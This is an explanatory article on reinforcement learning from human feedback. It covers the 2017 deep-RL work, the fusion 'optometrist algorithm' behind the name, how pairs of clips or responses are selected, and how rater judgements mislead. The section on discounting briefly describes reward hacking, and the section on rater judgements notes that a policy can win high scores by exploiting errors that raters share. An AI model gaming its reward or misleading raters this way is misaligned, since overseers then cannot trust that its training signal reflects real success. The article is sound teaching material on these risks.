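# The optometrist algorithm: learning a reward from pairwise human comparisons and training a policy on it

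## What the method is for and where its name comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system towards a goal that people cannot easily write down, though they can judge how well the system meets it. People compare two samples of the system's behaviour at a time and say which is better. A second system, the reward model, learns from those answers to score any behaviour numerically. Training then pushes the first system towards behaviour that scores well. Researchers got the method working on video games and complex simulated robots in 2017, and developers later adopted it for language models.

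The procedure resembles an eye test. The patient cannot write a prescription but can say which of two lenses is clearer, and the optometrist can find the right glasses from enough of those answers.

### Goals that are easier to recognise than to specify

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set out the method for deep neural networks, gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Any formula for success has to use what the robot's sensors measure, and it is far from obvious which combination of readings means that an egg is properly scrambled. A rough formula is easy to invent, but a robot can often satisfy it without doing what its designer wanted.

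A backflip is a smaller case of the same trouble. Anyone can see whether a simulated one-legged robot has done one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the same research, includes the formula that the researchers wrote when they tried to specify the flip by hand:

reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor term + 0.05 × backward slide)

The motor term multiplies the robot's motor commands by some of its measured velocities. The weight of 0.3 on height doesn't follow from the idea of a backflip. The formula took two hours to write and produced a flip, but the researchers described it as much less elegant than the one they got from about 900 human comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour.

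For other goals, nobody would know how to begin writing a formula. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the everyday examples of judging which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer, and which tone is kinder. Judging summaries is another example. In some fields a number is possible but arbitrary. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) mentions medical treatment, where a conventional reward has to assign a number to a patient's death, and only trial and error can show how that number affects the resulting treatment policy.

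The other obvious approach is to demonstrate the task. A system can copy an expert's recorded actions (imitation learning) or infer a reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). Both need somebody who can perform the task, and no person can show how a machine with many joints and a very non-human body should move. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that demonstrations do not reliably identify a single reward, that the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Judging takes less skill than demonstrating, since someone who cannot do a backflip can still rank two of them.

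### The four steps in outline

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program that acts is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and sends back an action *a*ₜ. In an Atari game the observation is the picture on the screen and the action is a move of the joystick. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; in current work the rule is a neural network. The full sequence of observations and actions in one run is a trajectory, and a short stretch cut out of it is a segment:

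σ = ((*o*₀, *a*₀), (*o*₁, *a*₁), …, (*o*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ₋₁))

For a language model the situation is a prompt, and the behaviour to judge is the response.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also returns a reward *r*ₜ at each step, a number such as the points just scored. Training adjusts the policy π to raise the total reward it can expect:

*J*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues used 0.99 for Atari, so a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now. The rewards are the training algorithm's only information about the goal. If they are given for something that usually accompanies success, training may well produce a policy that gets high reward without succeeding, which researchers call reward hacking.

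RLHF keeps this machinery and changes where the reward comes from.

1. The current policy acts, and the system picks pairs of segments from its trajectories. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. A rater, the person who gives comparisons, says which of the two is better, or calls a tie where the set-up allows one.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers, so that the behaviour raters preferred tends to get the higher score. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model links the gap between two scores to the probability of each answer.
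4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy with the reward model's scores in place of *r*ₜ.

The retrained policy behaves differently, so raters have new behavior to compare and the loop can repeat. Christiano and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the conference version that the method "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". The reward model learns the goal from the comparisons, and any conventional reinforcement learning algorithm that suits the task can then train the policy.

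### The fusion experiment behind the name

The name comes from plasma physics. In July 2017 a team from Google and the fusion company Tri Alpha Energy published a procedure it called the Optometrist Algorithm. The company's machine, C-2U, fired two spinning blobs of plasma into each other and was meant to keep the merged blob hot for up to ten milliseconds. It had more than a thousand settings, its vacuum and electrodes changed from day to day, and it could fire only about once every eight minutes. Even the company's own physicists disagreed about what good plasma performance was, according to *So there I was, firing a megawatt plasma collider at work* (Baltz, 2017), a Google engineer's account of the project.

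The team first reduced the settings to a small number of meta-parameters, each of which stood for a group of related controls, and adjusted about 20 of them in most runs. Each day began with repeats of a few recent shots, and the operator picked the best as the reference. The algorithm then chose a random direction and shifted all the meta-parameters at once, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot. After the team fired the machine with the new settings, an expert compared the measurements from the new shot and the reference shot. The expert judged the new shot better, worse or "about the same", which meant it had an even chance of being as good if repeated. The new shot became the reference unless the expert judged it worse. Accepting near-ties kept the search from getting stuck at settings that were better only than those close to them. The algorithm also adjusted its step size so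 that the expert accepted roughly a third of its proposals.

The team ran 150 shots this way over seven experiment days in September 2015, plus about 40 to establish references. At first they aimed to keep the plasma stable for longer. Then the operator noticed a few shots in which the plasma's total energy briefly rose, and the team began to pursue that instead. This led to a regime in which the heating beams more than made up for the losses for about two milliseconds, a first for the machine. The team reported a reduction of more than 50% in the energy loss rate, but the halving was in the rate at which electrons conducted heat away, which fell from about 2,400 to 1,200 per second. The overall loss rate fell from about 1,250 to 1,000 per second or less. It is also hard to say how much the algorithm contributed, because the team reported no comparison with another search method on the same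 machine. The expert's contribution is clearer. As Baltz pointed out, the team had not necessarily expected rising energy, so it would have been difficult to put into an objective function beforehand.

In this procedure the human's choices direct the search. Each choice determines which shot is the reference and is not used again. The procedure trains no reward model, whereas in RLHF the human's answers train one, which then supplies scores that a person would otherwise have to give. Data analysis left only two or three minutes to enter new settings before the next shot, so the team loaded a branching tree of proposals in advance, nine levels deep and 512 shots in all, and the operator moved down it one choice at a time.

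The distinction between the two is not absolute. *Another Step Towards Breakeven Fusion* (Baltz, 2021) describes a later version for the successor machine, in which the team fitted a logistic regression to the expert's yes-or-no decisions and used it to guide the next trials. The regression is a small learned model of the expert's preferences, although the physicists still compared the experiments themselves.

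Elsewhere the name still refers to a direct search, its original meaning. Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, had 30 volunteers tune how a robot arm passed them an object. The volunteers chose between two handovers at a time while the algorithm varied the speed, then the three coordinates of the meeting point, then the force needed to pull the object free. Tuning took about 19 choices and 10 to 12 minutes, and the algorithm again learned no reward. The researchers came across the fusion work only while writing up their own.

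The name "optometrist algorithm" fits the four-step loop by analogy, but almost everyone calls the loop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that early papers also called it reinforcement learning from human preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the current name to work on language models in 2021 and 2022.

### Why a model has to stand in for the rater

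A fusion machine that fires every eight minutes leaves an expert time to look at every shot. A simulated game runs far faster than anyone can watch, and reinforcement learning needs an enormous amount of it. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained each policy for 50 million steps and collected 5,500 human comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps. The raters therefore saw at most

5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps,

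or about 0.55% of the run. That works out at one answer for every 9,000 steps or so.

The clips play at 15 steps per second, so 275,000 steps is about five hours of footage and 50 million steps is more than 900 hours. Covering the whole run once would take a million comparisons. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing costs about $25. With the reward model, human judgement and computing therefore cost about the same. Without it, a million comparisons would take about a thousand hours and cost around $7,200, for one policy in one game.

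The ratio is similar for the backflip, which the policy practised for about 70 hours. If every clip lasted 1.5 seconds, as was standard in the robot tasks, a person saw 45 minutes of footage over 900 comparisons, or roughly 1% of the practice.

The reward model also supplies the reward that the reinforcement-learning algorithm needs at every step. A comparison records only which of two clips a rater preferred, not which of the 25 steps made it better, so the model is needed even for clips that raters have seen. For the 99.45% of the Atari run that no rater sees, the model's score is the only judgement available, so the method depends on that score being roughly right.

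### The work before 2017

The idea of learning from comparisons was several years old by then. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups that independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. One group was interested in robot swarms, where the desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward to give a single robot. In that group's follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an expert ranked each new demonstration against the best one so far, much as the fusion team would later do with its reference shot. Unlike the fusion team, *APRIL* kept all the rankings and fitted a utility function to them. It described a trajectory **u** by the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of typical sensor-and-motor states, and learned a weight for each state, so that the trajectory's utility was the weighted sum ⟨**w**, **u**⟩.

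The algorithm scores behaviour instead of the policy's parameters because a tiny change in a neural network's weights can send a robot left instead of right at an obstacle, and the expert's preferences concern where the robot goes. In two small simulations, a car escaping from a valley and a course of cancer treatment, the algorithm matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings. The "expert" in both was a program applying a fixed rule, so these tests did not show how the method would handle a real person's mistakes.

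Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short clips that began from the same state, arguing that people find short clips easier to assess. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip closer to it. They too used a simulated expert, on four standard control problems. Two years later, Akrour and colleagues added a model of the user's errors to the learning, allowed for users who change their minds, and tried the method on a physical Nao robot. Their conference poster already describes a four-step loop in which the computer shows two solutions, the expert picks one, the computer updates its estimate of the expert's utility, and it searches for the next solution to show.

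Christiano and colleagues mainly added scale. They used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model, and moved to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to games where the system's only input was images. Like Wilson's group, they had people compare short clips, but they dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state, since a complicated simulation cannot simply be reset to any state. Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The researchers estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time, since a clip of a second or two takes much less time to watch than a whole trajectory.

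## Step one: sampling behaviour to compare

The first step involves deciding how much behaviour to include in each sample and which pairs to show a rater. Christiano and colleagues cut 1.5-second clips from their simulated robots' trajectories, which came to between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task. Their Atari clips were 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds. With a language model, the rater usually compares two or more complete responses, so there is no need to cut clips.

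### How long a clip should be

A person comparing whole trajectories has to give one judgement covering what may be a thousand steps. A single frame isolates one moment, but a still picture of a robot in mid-air doesn't show whether the robot is rising or falling.

Christiano and colleagues tested single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks and got much worse results. They would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the results with clips. They did not run this test on Atari, where the reward model already takes in several consecutive frames. In general, the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips.

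The researchers chose the clip length based on how long raters took to judge clips. Raters needed a while to understand what was happening even in a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip in this linear range, and contractors then took three to five seconds on an average comparison.

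There is probably no single best length. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analysed the trade-off for a method that trains a policy on comparisons of segments without a reward model. They assumed that a rater judges a segment of *L* steps by the reward in it plus a guess about how well things will go from its last step onwards, and that the guess can be wrong by up to ν. If raters can watch *N* steps in total, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

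(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(*L* log(2/δ) / *N*) + γ^(*L*−1) ν

The square-root term grows with *L*, because fewer long segments fit into the same viewing time. The other term shrinks with *L*, because discounting reduces the weight of the guess about the future. More viewing time reduces only the square-root term, so it favours longer segments. The researchers found this pattern on a simulated running robot, where they tried lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six amounts of viewing time, the largest 32 times the smallest. A program gave the preferences, though, so the experiment left out the time people need to orient themselves.

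The two 2017 clips did not have to begin from the same state, so one might start with the player's ship safe and the other with a shot about to hit it. Contractors were therefore instructed to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there, including how many lives it had left. If the agent was already dead at the start, they were to treat the clip as average play.

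This doesn't remove the problem, since a good player in a hopeless position still produces a bad clip. The reward model needs many comparisons to separate bad luck from bad play. In Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were confusing.

### How much one answer can teach

Some questions are a waste of a rater's time because everyone knows the answer. The Bradley–Terry model makes it possible to say how much of a waste. Let *d* be the score of sample A minus the score of sample B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

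*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The rater's answer is *y* = 1 for A and *y* = 0 for B. Its log-likelihood is *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), which has slope *y* − *p* and second derivative −*p*(1 − *p*) with respect to *d*. The more sharply the log-likelihood curves, the narrower the range of plausible values for *d*. The Fisher information is the expected second derivative with its sign reversed, which here is *p*(1 − *p*). Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, use it as the basis for choosing questions.

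Information from independent answers adds up, so the standard error of the estimate of *d* after *n* answers is about 1/√(*n* *p*(1 − *p*)). The last column below gives the number of answers needed, by this formula, to bring the standard error down to 0.5.

| Probability that A wins | Score difference *d* | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | about 44 |
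| 0.99 | 4.6 | about 0.01 | about 404 |

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) likens a lopsided comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either player.

### Ignorance and indifference

Only some pairs with a prediction near 0.5 are worth asking about. The reward model may be uncertain which option the rater prefers, or it may correctly predict that the rater has no preference. In the second case the answer is random, and asking again only confirms that the scores are close.

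Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. If it tries to halve the range with each question, it may ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. They also proved that volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions, gives its highest score to questions whose two options are identical. The rule worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tended to get stuck on other, more useful ones.

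Their alternative was to choose the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = *H*(answer) − E[*H*(answer | reward function)]

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals 1 for a fair coin toss. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own hesitation, meaning the uncertainty that would remain even given the person's true reward function. For two identical options both terms are 1, so the gain is zero. The gain is highest for questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers the system can't predict.

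An ensemble gives a rough way to estimate this. It consists of several reward models, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons. If the data already settle a question, the models should agree on it, even when what they agree on is a toss-up. If the data leave it open, they are free to differ. Here are three invented pairs and the predictions of three models:

| Pair | Predicted probability that A wins | Average | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
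|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good clips | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One clip obviously better | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98 | below 0.001 | below 0.01 |
| A question the data leave open | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.48 |

The average alone cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one. The variance can.

Bıyık and colleagues had 15 participants answer questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answer questions about a real robot arm, with half the questions chosen by each rule. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the resulting behaviour. The method depends on a decent model of when people hesitate.

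### The 2017 selection rule and its mixed record

Christiano and colleagues used the variance. To choose 100 questions, for example, their system would:

1. draw 1,000 candidate pairs of clips, ten times as many as the rater will see;
2. have each of three reward models predict the probability that the first clip in each pair wins;
3. compute the variance of the three predictions for each pair;
4. send the rater the 100 pairs with the highest variance.

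The researchers called this a crude approximation. Ideally, they wrote, the system would estimate how valuable each answer was likely to be.

They then compared this selection method with picking pairs at random, using 700 simulated answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. The selection made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, read the same results as an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks, but each curve is based on only three to five runs, so the exact share is unreliable. A follow-up on Atari, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), went back to random clips because the ensemble's estimates did not improve results and slowed the updates to the reward model.

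One possible reason is that variance depends on the true score difference as well as on the errors in the models' estimates. Suppose the models' estimates of a score difference are typically off by 1 in either direction. If the true difference is 0, their predictions range from about 0.27 to 0.73. If it is 4, the same errors give a range of only 0.95 to 0.99, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) proved in *S-EPOA* that the variance rule favours pairs with similar true scores when the errors are independent and equally large for every clip.

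Those are also the pairs that people get wrong. In the same work, human labellers agreed with the true reward less often as the gap between two clips narrowed. The proof is limited, however, because any one model will make almost the same error on two clips that look almost the same, and those errors cancel out. The rule should therefore avoid true duplicates, and the risk comes from clips that look different but are about equally good.

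Mu and colleagues responded by first training the policy on a range of distinct skills, then favouring pairs from skills with clearly different predicted returns and high variance. They tested the method with a simulated rater that answered at random whenever two trajectories had similar returns, which is the weakness the method was designed to handle. It beat the alternatives on most of the simulated tasks.

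Other results are more favourable to the original rule. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes several ways to choose pairs, including random choice, a single model's uncertainty, and a version of the variance rule that also spreads out its choices. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used plain variance because it reliably produced the best policies of the benchmark's options, again with simulated raters. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, got only a modest gain from choosing uncertain pairs and kept to random ones. They instead tried to make the pool of clips more varied by having the agent explore widely before the first question.

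On balance, variance selection seems worth trying for robots and games, but nobody should count on it to save many labels.

### Sampling responses from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Two responses to the same prompt can differ because the draws are random, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The model computes a number *z* for each possible token, and at temperature *T* the token's probability is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the more likely token's probability rises to about 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.75 at a temperature of 2.

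As the temperature approaches zero, the two responses become identical, leaving nothing to compare. A high temperature makes them more varied but also introduces mistakes the model would rarely make in normal use, and a preference for a sensible answer over a garbled one provides little information. Even at ordinary temperatures, the differences can be slight. Lambert shows a pair of responses that ChatGPT offered him, so close in content that any preference between them would be mostly noise. He also stresses that the responses should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write differently.

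Selecting pairs by ensemble variance has worked less well for text summaries than for games. Gleave and Irving had their system select 4,096 comparisons to train on from a large set that people had already judged, each time picking the most promising of 16 random pairs. Neither variance nor two other rules clearly beat random choice. In a separate test with known answer probabilities, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with its errors. They suspected that the models were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained language model. They also noted that a system free to generate new pairs might do better than one restricted to an existing set.

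Shen and colleagues had more success by looking at what a pair differs in. They described each response by a list of numbers taken from the reward model's last hidden layer. If **x** is the difference between the two lists, the information in a comparison becomes a matrix:

*p*(1 − *p*) **x** **x**ᵀ

Two near-identical responses have **x** close to zero, so the pair scores badly even though *p* is 0.5. To choose a batch, the method adds up the matrices and looks for the batch whose sum has the largest determinant, which discourages repetition. Suppose there are two features, every prediction is 0.5, and the responses in each pair differ by 1 in a single feature. Two pairs that differ in the first feature give a determinant of zero, while one pair for each feature gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

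They tested eight selection methods on responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The determinant rule and a variant that takes earlier answers into account gave the best and most stable reward models. Using smaller batches and retraining between them helped further. However, the labels came from another reward model, and the approach depends on the hidden layer capturing what raters care about.

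### Steering the policy towards unfamiliar responses

All these rules choose from the responses the policy produces, so if it almost never writes a certain kind of response, no selection rule can show one to a rater. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) addresses this with DEPO, a method that changes the policy's training so that it keeps producing responses that past comparisons have barely covered.

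DEPO also represents a pair by the difference **x** between two lists of numbers, this time from the language model's own last layer. It keeps a running record of past comparisons, **V** = λ**I** + Σ **x** **x**ᵀ, where **I** is the identity matrix and λ a small constant. The bonus for a pair is

*b* = *c* √(**x**ᵀ **V**⁻¹ **x**)

with *c* setting its overall size. If λ is 1 and **x** has length 1, a kind of difference that is absent from the record gets a bonus of *c*. After three comparisons along the same direction the bonus is *c*/2, and after 99 it is *c*/10.

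The policy learns directly from the comparisons through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DEPO adds a term for each response *y*′ drawn in earlier rounds for a prompt *x*:

σ(β log[π(*y*′ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*′ | *x*)] + *b*)

σ is the logistic function, β a constant, and π_ref the reference policy, the model as it stood before this training. The logistic function is steepest at zero. If training has made a response much less likely than it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is negative, and a moderate bonus moves the sum back towards the steep part. Training then pushes harder to restore that response. This fits the researchers' aim, which was to stop the policy from writing off possibly good responses on thin evidence.

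The experiments compared DEPO with plain DPO and two earlier exploration methods, XPO and POPO, over three rounds of sampling and training. The first two columns of results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The remaining columns give the percentage of programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on the first attempt.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 (general instructions) | Easy code | Medium code | Hard code |
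|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 38.2 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The clearest are about four points, on easy and medium code. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all four methods scored within 0.2 points of each other. DEPO's comparisons covered a wider range of differences than the others', as intended. A reward model judged the general responses, and for code, the program that passed more tests was preferred. Because no person gave any of the labels, the results don't show how well the method works with raters who hesitate or make mistakes.

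Zhang and colleagues also varied which model wrote the responses. When the current policy wrote both, the win rate on general prompts after three rounds was 92.5%. When one response came from the previous round's policy and the other from the original model, the win rate was 91.7% and the average reward was also lower. The researchers suggest that the mixed pairs were often too easy. As the policy improves, the original model's response loses more predictably, and *p*(1 − *p*) falls towards zero.

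## Step two: asking people which behaviour is better, and how their judgements mislead

After the system chooses a pair, a person judges which behaviour is better, and mistakes in these judgements can affect the policy. Random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that most raters share remain, and a policy can earn a high score by producing the behaviour that causes them.

### One question from 2017

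In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a contractor watched a left clip and a right clip and pressed one of four arrow keys. Suppose the agent's ship destroys an enemy in the left clip, and an enemy destroys the ship in the right clip. The contractor presses the left key, and the system stores a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, called segments, and μ is a pair of weights that add up to 1 and record the contractor's preference between them.

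| Answer | Key | Stored weights μ |
|---|---|---|
| Left clip is better | left | (1, 0) |
| Right clip is better | right | (0, 1) |
| Tie | up | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Can't tell | down | nothing stored |

A tie is useful evidence that the two scores should be close. A "can't tell" answer adds no information, and the instructions asked contractors to use it only when they were truly confused. The triple does not record how much better the winner was.

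The contractors' main instruction was to "select the one in which better things happen". They first had to play each Atari game for five minutes, and they got a short guide to each robot task. For the one-legged Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further right, and height decided near-ties. For a robot arm reaching for a dot, staying at a middling distance throughout was better than being close for half the clip and far away for the rest. These guides described part of the goal, though in ordinary words and without weights. The Hopper's backflip had no such guide because the researchers compared those clips themselves.

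With language models, the rater usually picks a point on a scale. Lambert describes a common five-point version that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early interface at the AI company Anthropic had eight points, so raters could not choose a tie. Developers often ignore how strong the preference was and train the reward model only on which response won. The winning response may still be wrong, only less so than the other.

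### Comparing or scoring

In his essay *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano argues against having raters give each clip or response a mark out of ten instead of comparing two. He found it hard to imagine marking an action on its own, because the right mark depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. For example, a clumsy backflip deserves a higher mark from a robot that could not stand up yesterday than from one that has mastered the move.

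Marks also have to be both sensitive and consistent. If they don't reflect small improvements, the system isn't rewarded for making them. But inconsistent marking easily hides small improvements. Suppose two responses differ by 0.2 points in quality and each mark is typically off by 1 point. The difference between the two marks is typically off by about 1.4 points, and the better response gets the higher mark only about 56% of the time. A rater who sees both responses together can look directly at what differs.

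Christiano and colleagues tested part of this case for comparisons over scores in 2017. They trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, taken from the simulator. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where they had clipped the rewards so that in effect only the sign mattered, neither method was consistently better. No person gave any of these labels, so the test concerns what a network can learn from perfect scores and perfect comparisons. The researchers gave no figures for their other claim, that people compare more consistently than they score.

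Better evidence about people comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. The experts marked each painting in their genre from 1 to 5 on brush technique, composition and three other qualities, and also compared pairs of paintings on these qualities. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's *W* from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the marks. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality. Comparing took much more work, at 3,060 comparisons per expert against 250 marks, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

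Comparisons have their own drawback, because they show which option people prefer but not by how much. Zhao and colleagues needed the marks to put paintings from different genres on one scale. For language models, the missing information can change which model looks best. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, even though its improvements total 0.4 against Model A's 100.

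They also proved that no algorithm can solve this problem using comparisons alone. If two models are each better on one of two prompts, two developers may agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are then identical, but they want different models, so any algorithm that uses only the data must choose the wrong model for one of them. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, but people may choose the corrected response nearly every time whether the correction is to a spelling mistake or a drug dose, so the estimates can be similar.

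As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that the extra question made the work take 6–10% longer. In a small experiment that checked which of two models each method favoured, training on these amounts led to the model the labeller preferred in 90% of cases, and training on plain choices did so in 83%. In full training, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% for amounts and 51.1% for choices. When the researchers weighted each pair by what labellers would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The amounts are still judgements about a pair, so the result supports asking how much better one response is than the other, but it doesn't support marking responses one at a time.

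### How often raters agree

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) cites a finding that Anthropic's researchers agreed 63% of the time with the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Wu's own 50 online participants matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

Other studies report higher agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed most about law and science and least about the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs in which two different language models wrote the responses.

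People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

A simple model helps to interpret these percentages. Suppose every rater picks the better response with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

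agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

| Whose answers | Agreement | Implied *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's participants and HH-RLHF's labels | 56.1% | 0.67 |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.75 |
| The same people three days apart | 68.0% | 0.80 |
| Experts on research reports | 71.4% | 0.83 |
| Annotators in *TaP* | about 80% | 0.89 |

This model of raters is crude, because real raters are nearly always right about obvious pairs and little better than chance on close ones. Some disagreement also reflects what different people want, which is a problem for any single score. But the model does show that low agreement is less alarming than it looks. The research-report paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on its labels. Under this model of raters, however, a system that always picked the better report would match an individual expert about 83% of the time,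 and a majority vote of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time.

The choice of rater matters even when hiring experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used a dataset in which crowdworkers and screened experts had judged the same 10,461 pairs. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs, though a ranking of only a few models can hide this.

### What else influences the answer

Voting helps only if raters make different mistakes. Lambert lists several mistakes that raters share, including a preference for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that open well. People also tend to approve flawed answers that sound assertive, according to earlier research cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Developers can detect and correct for length and formatting fairly easily because a program can measure both, but it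 is harder to measure whether a confident tone is justified.

Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on their judgements. Wu's participants chose between two AI responses, then justified their choice on a separate page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

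The experiment suggests that a fluent justification is poor evidence that the rater compared the responses carefully. It doesn't show that 91% of preferences had no basis, because the participants had already made their choice, the page no longer displayed both responses, and no real labelling system swaps the responses. A rater could also have had a good reason for preferring one of two unfamiliar texts and later forgotten which one it was.

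Raters may also judge behaviour by what they think the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A clip of the car driving perfectly along the cliff looks better because the car arrives sooner, but the rater should prefer the inland road if the trained car will make small mistakes.

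A small example makes the condition exact. A safe action earns 0. A risky action leads to a second choice, where the right move earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. If the agent will make the right move with probability *w*, the risky action is worth

10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) = 20*w* − 10

The first action is worth 8 when *w* = 0.9 and −2 when *w* = 0.4, so a rater who sees only that action has to guess *w*. Dandekar and colleagues therefore assume that raters score each action by how much better it is than what they would expect from the agent they imagine.

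In an experiment to test this on people, one group watched a video of a self-driving car behaving well, another watched one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then judged the same kind of pairs, in which one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Each group had 46 people after attention checks. Those who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither video group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

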